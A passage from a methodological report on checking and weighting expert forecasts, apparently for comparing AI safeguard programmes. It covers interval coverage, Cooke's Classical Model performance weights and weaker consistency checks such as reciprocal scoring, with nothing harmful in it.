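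The organiser would do better to show the expert the table and ask whether they want to change their R for the audits and incident reporting than to stretch it to correct for the compression. Ten answers are too few to estimate k precisely, and compression on tests of safeguards may differ from compression on catastrophic risk. DellaVigna and Vivalt do make a similar adjustment, shrinking forecasts because forecasters overestimate effects, but they have thousands of forecasts to learn from.

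Interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the measured ratio. A well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain about nine of the ten measured ratios, and this expert's contain six. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the measured ratio, six or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time, so the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. A result of eight would be only weak evidence of this, because a well-calibrated expert gets eight or fewer about a quarter of the time.

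Ten questions can therefore expose severe overconfidence but can't distinguish good experts from slightly better ones. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

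Questions that share a cause provide even less information than their number suggests. If all ten come from one evaluation and the model turns out to be unusually easy to attack, every expert may err in the same direction on all ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The organiser should therefore take questions from several developers, models and kinds of safeguard.

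### Weighting experts by their scores

Experts could pass any test of coverage by giving intervals from 0.001 to 1,000. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, prevents this by scoring experts on how narrow their intervals are as well as how well calibrated, and then weights each expert's estimates by those scores.

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question, which the best estimate and the 90% interval above can stand in for. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The organiser measures the mismatch with

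T = 2N × the sum, over the four ranges, of s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a range, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large. The organiser multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals, and the product sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

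Of the ten measured ratios above, 1, 3, 3 and 3 fell in the first expert's four ranges, so T is 7.3 and the calibration score is 0.064. Suppose a second expert has counts of 1, 4, 5 and 0, for a calibration score of 0.68, but has wider intervals and so half the first expert's information score. The first expert then gets 16% of the weight and the second gets 84%. If one measured ratio had landed just inside the first expert's interval instead of above it, that expert's calibration score would rise to 0.31 and their weight to 48%.

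Performance weights have done better than their heavy dependence on one question would suggest. Researchers usually test them by calculating the weights from most of a study's test questions and scoring the weighted panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. With more studies, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) raised the count to 42 of 49, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They also shuffled answers between experts at random and found that luck could not explain the differences in the experts' performance. Weighting has many poor performers to discount, since fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*.

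*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early support for performance weighting came from scoring it with its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Later tests use different questions but the same formula. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights, but performance weights won overall because they gave narrower intervals.

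Cooke and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the central estimates, which the formula doesn't reward. The plain average of the experts' medians had an error 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted panel's and 1.46 times as large as the error from combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Performance weighting itself therefore reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.13 (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using the answers. Some of that improvement may not carry over to ratios, since the geometric mean already limits the effect of a few very high estimates.

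Hemming and colleagues conclude from their case study that weighting experts by their performance can help, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance. Experiments with panels of language models suggest that it helps most when some members are weak. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging is competitive when every member is strong but becomes fragile when weak ones are added.

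Equal weights are the sensible default for a panel of six to ten experts and about ten test questions. The organiser can also calculate Cooke's weights and report both results. If the two results favour different programmes, the funder should check which expert accounts for the difference and how many questions that expert's weight depends on.

### Weaker checks, in order

An organiser without test questions can check only whether answers agree with other answers. The table starts with the most informative kind of agreement, the kind least likely to occur by chance.

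| Check | What a failure reveals | How experts who are all wrong can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent panels give similar ratios | The result depends on who was invited or who was persuasive | Both panels rely on the same mistaken sources |
| Experts correctly forecast another panel's ratio | They don't understand how their colleagues think | Everyone knows the conventional answer |
| Experts give the same ratio weeks later | They made up the answer on the day | They remember it, or hold a fixed false belief |
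| Two question formats give the same ratio | The wording produced the answer | They converted one answer into the other |

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried the first two checks together. In August 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact with each other, and each forecaster earned more for coming closer to the other team's median. The two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83.

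Yet the forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual total was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since an error in the total may cancel when one policy is compared with another. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The correlation also covers only the order of the policies, not the ratio of lives saved by one to lives saved by another.

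This check is worth the effort because it is independent of the experts' judgements. Agreement within one group, such as Sempere's grant evaluators reached after an hour's discussion, is easier to get but weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate.

Asking people to forecast another panel's answer is useful mainly because it makes them try harder. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 members of the public predict outcomes such as oil prices and the weather. Those who could win a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those who could win it for matching the actual outcomes, and more accurate than those whose prize was awarded by lottery. On a second measure, which included the percentiles people gave, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the outcomes.

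Such a prize discourages people from using what only they know. An auditor who has seen an unpublished failure of incident reporting has a better chance of winning by ignoring it if the other panel hasn't heard of it. In the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The organiser should therefore ask each expert for their own ratio before asking them to forecast the other panel's.

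Stability over time is easy to check, but only if nothing relevant has happened between the estimates. After the laboratory trial, 65 of the forecasters learned results that surprised most of them, and 30 left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged. Some may have had good reasons, but keeping the same estimate doesn't show that it was right.

Agreement between formats comes last because an expert can produce it with simple arithmetic. Even when different people answer each version, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied how they asked for forecasts, including the units and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. The format mostly made little difference, although sliders with a wider range drew higher forecasts. Yet on average across the 66 projects, forecasters expected effects that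 were too large.
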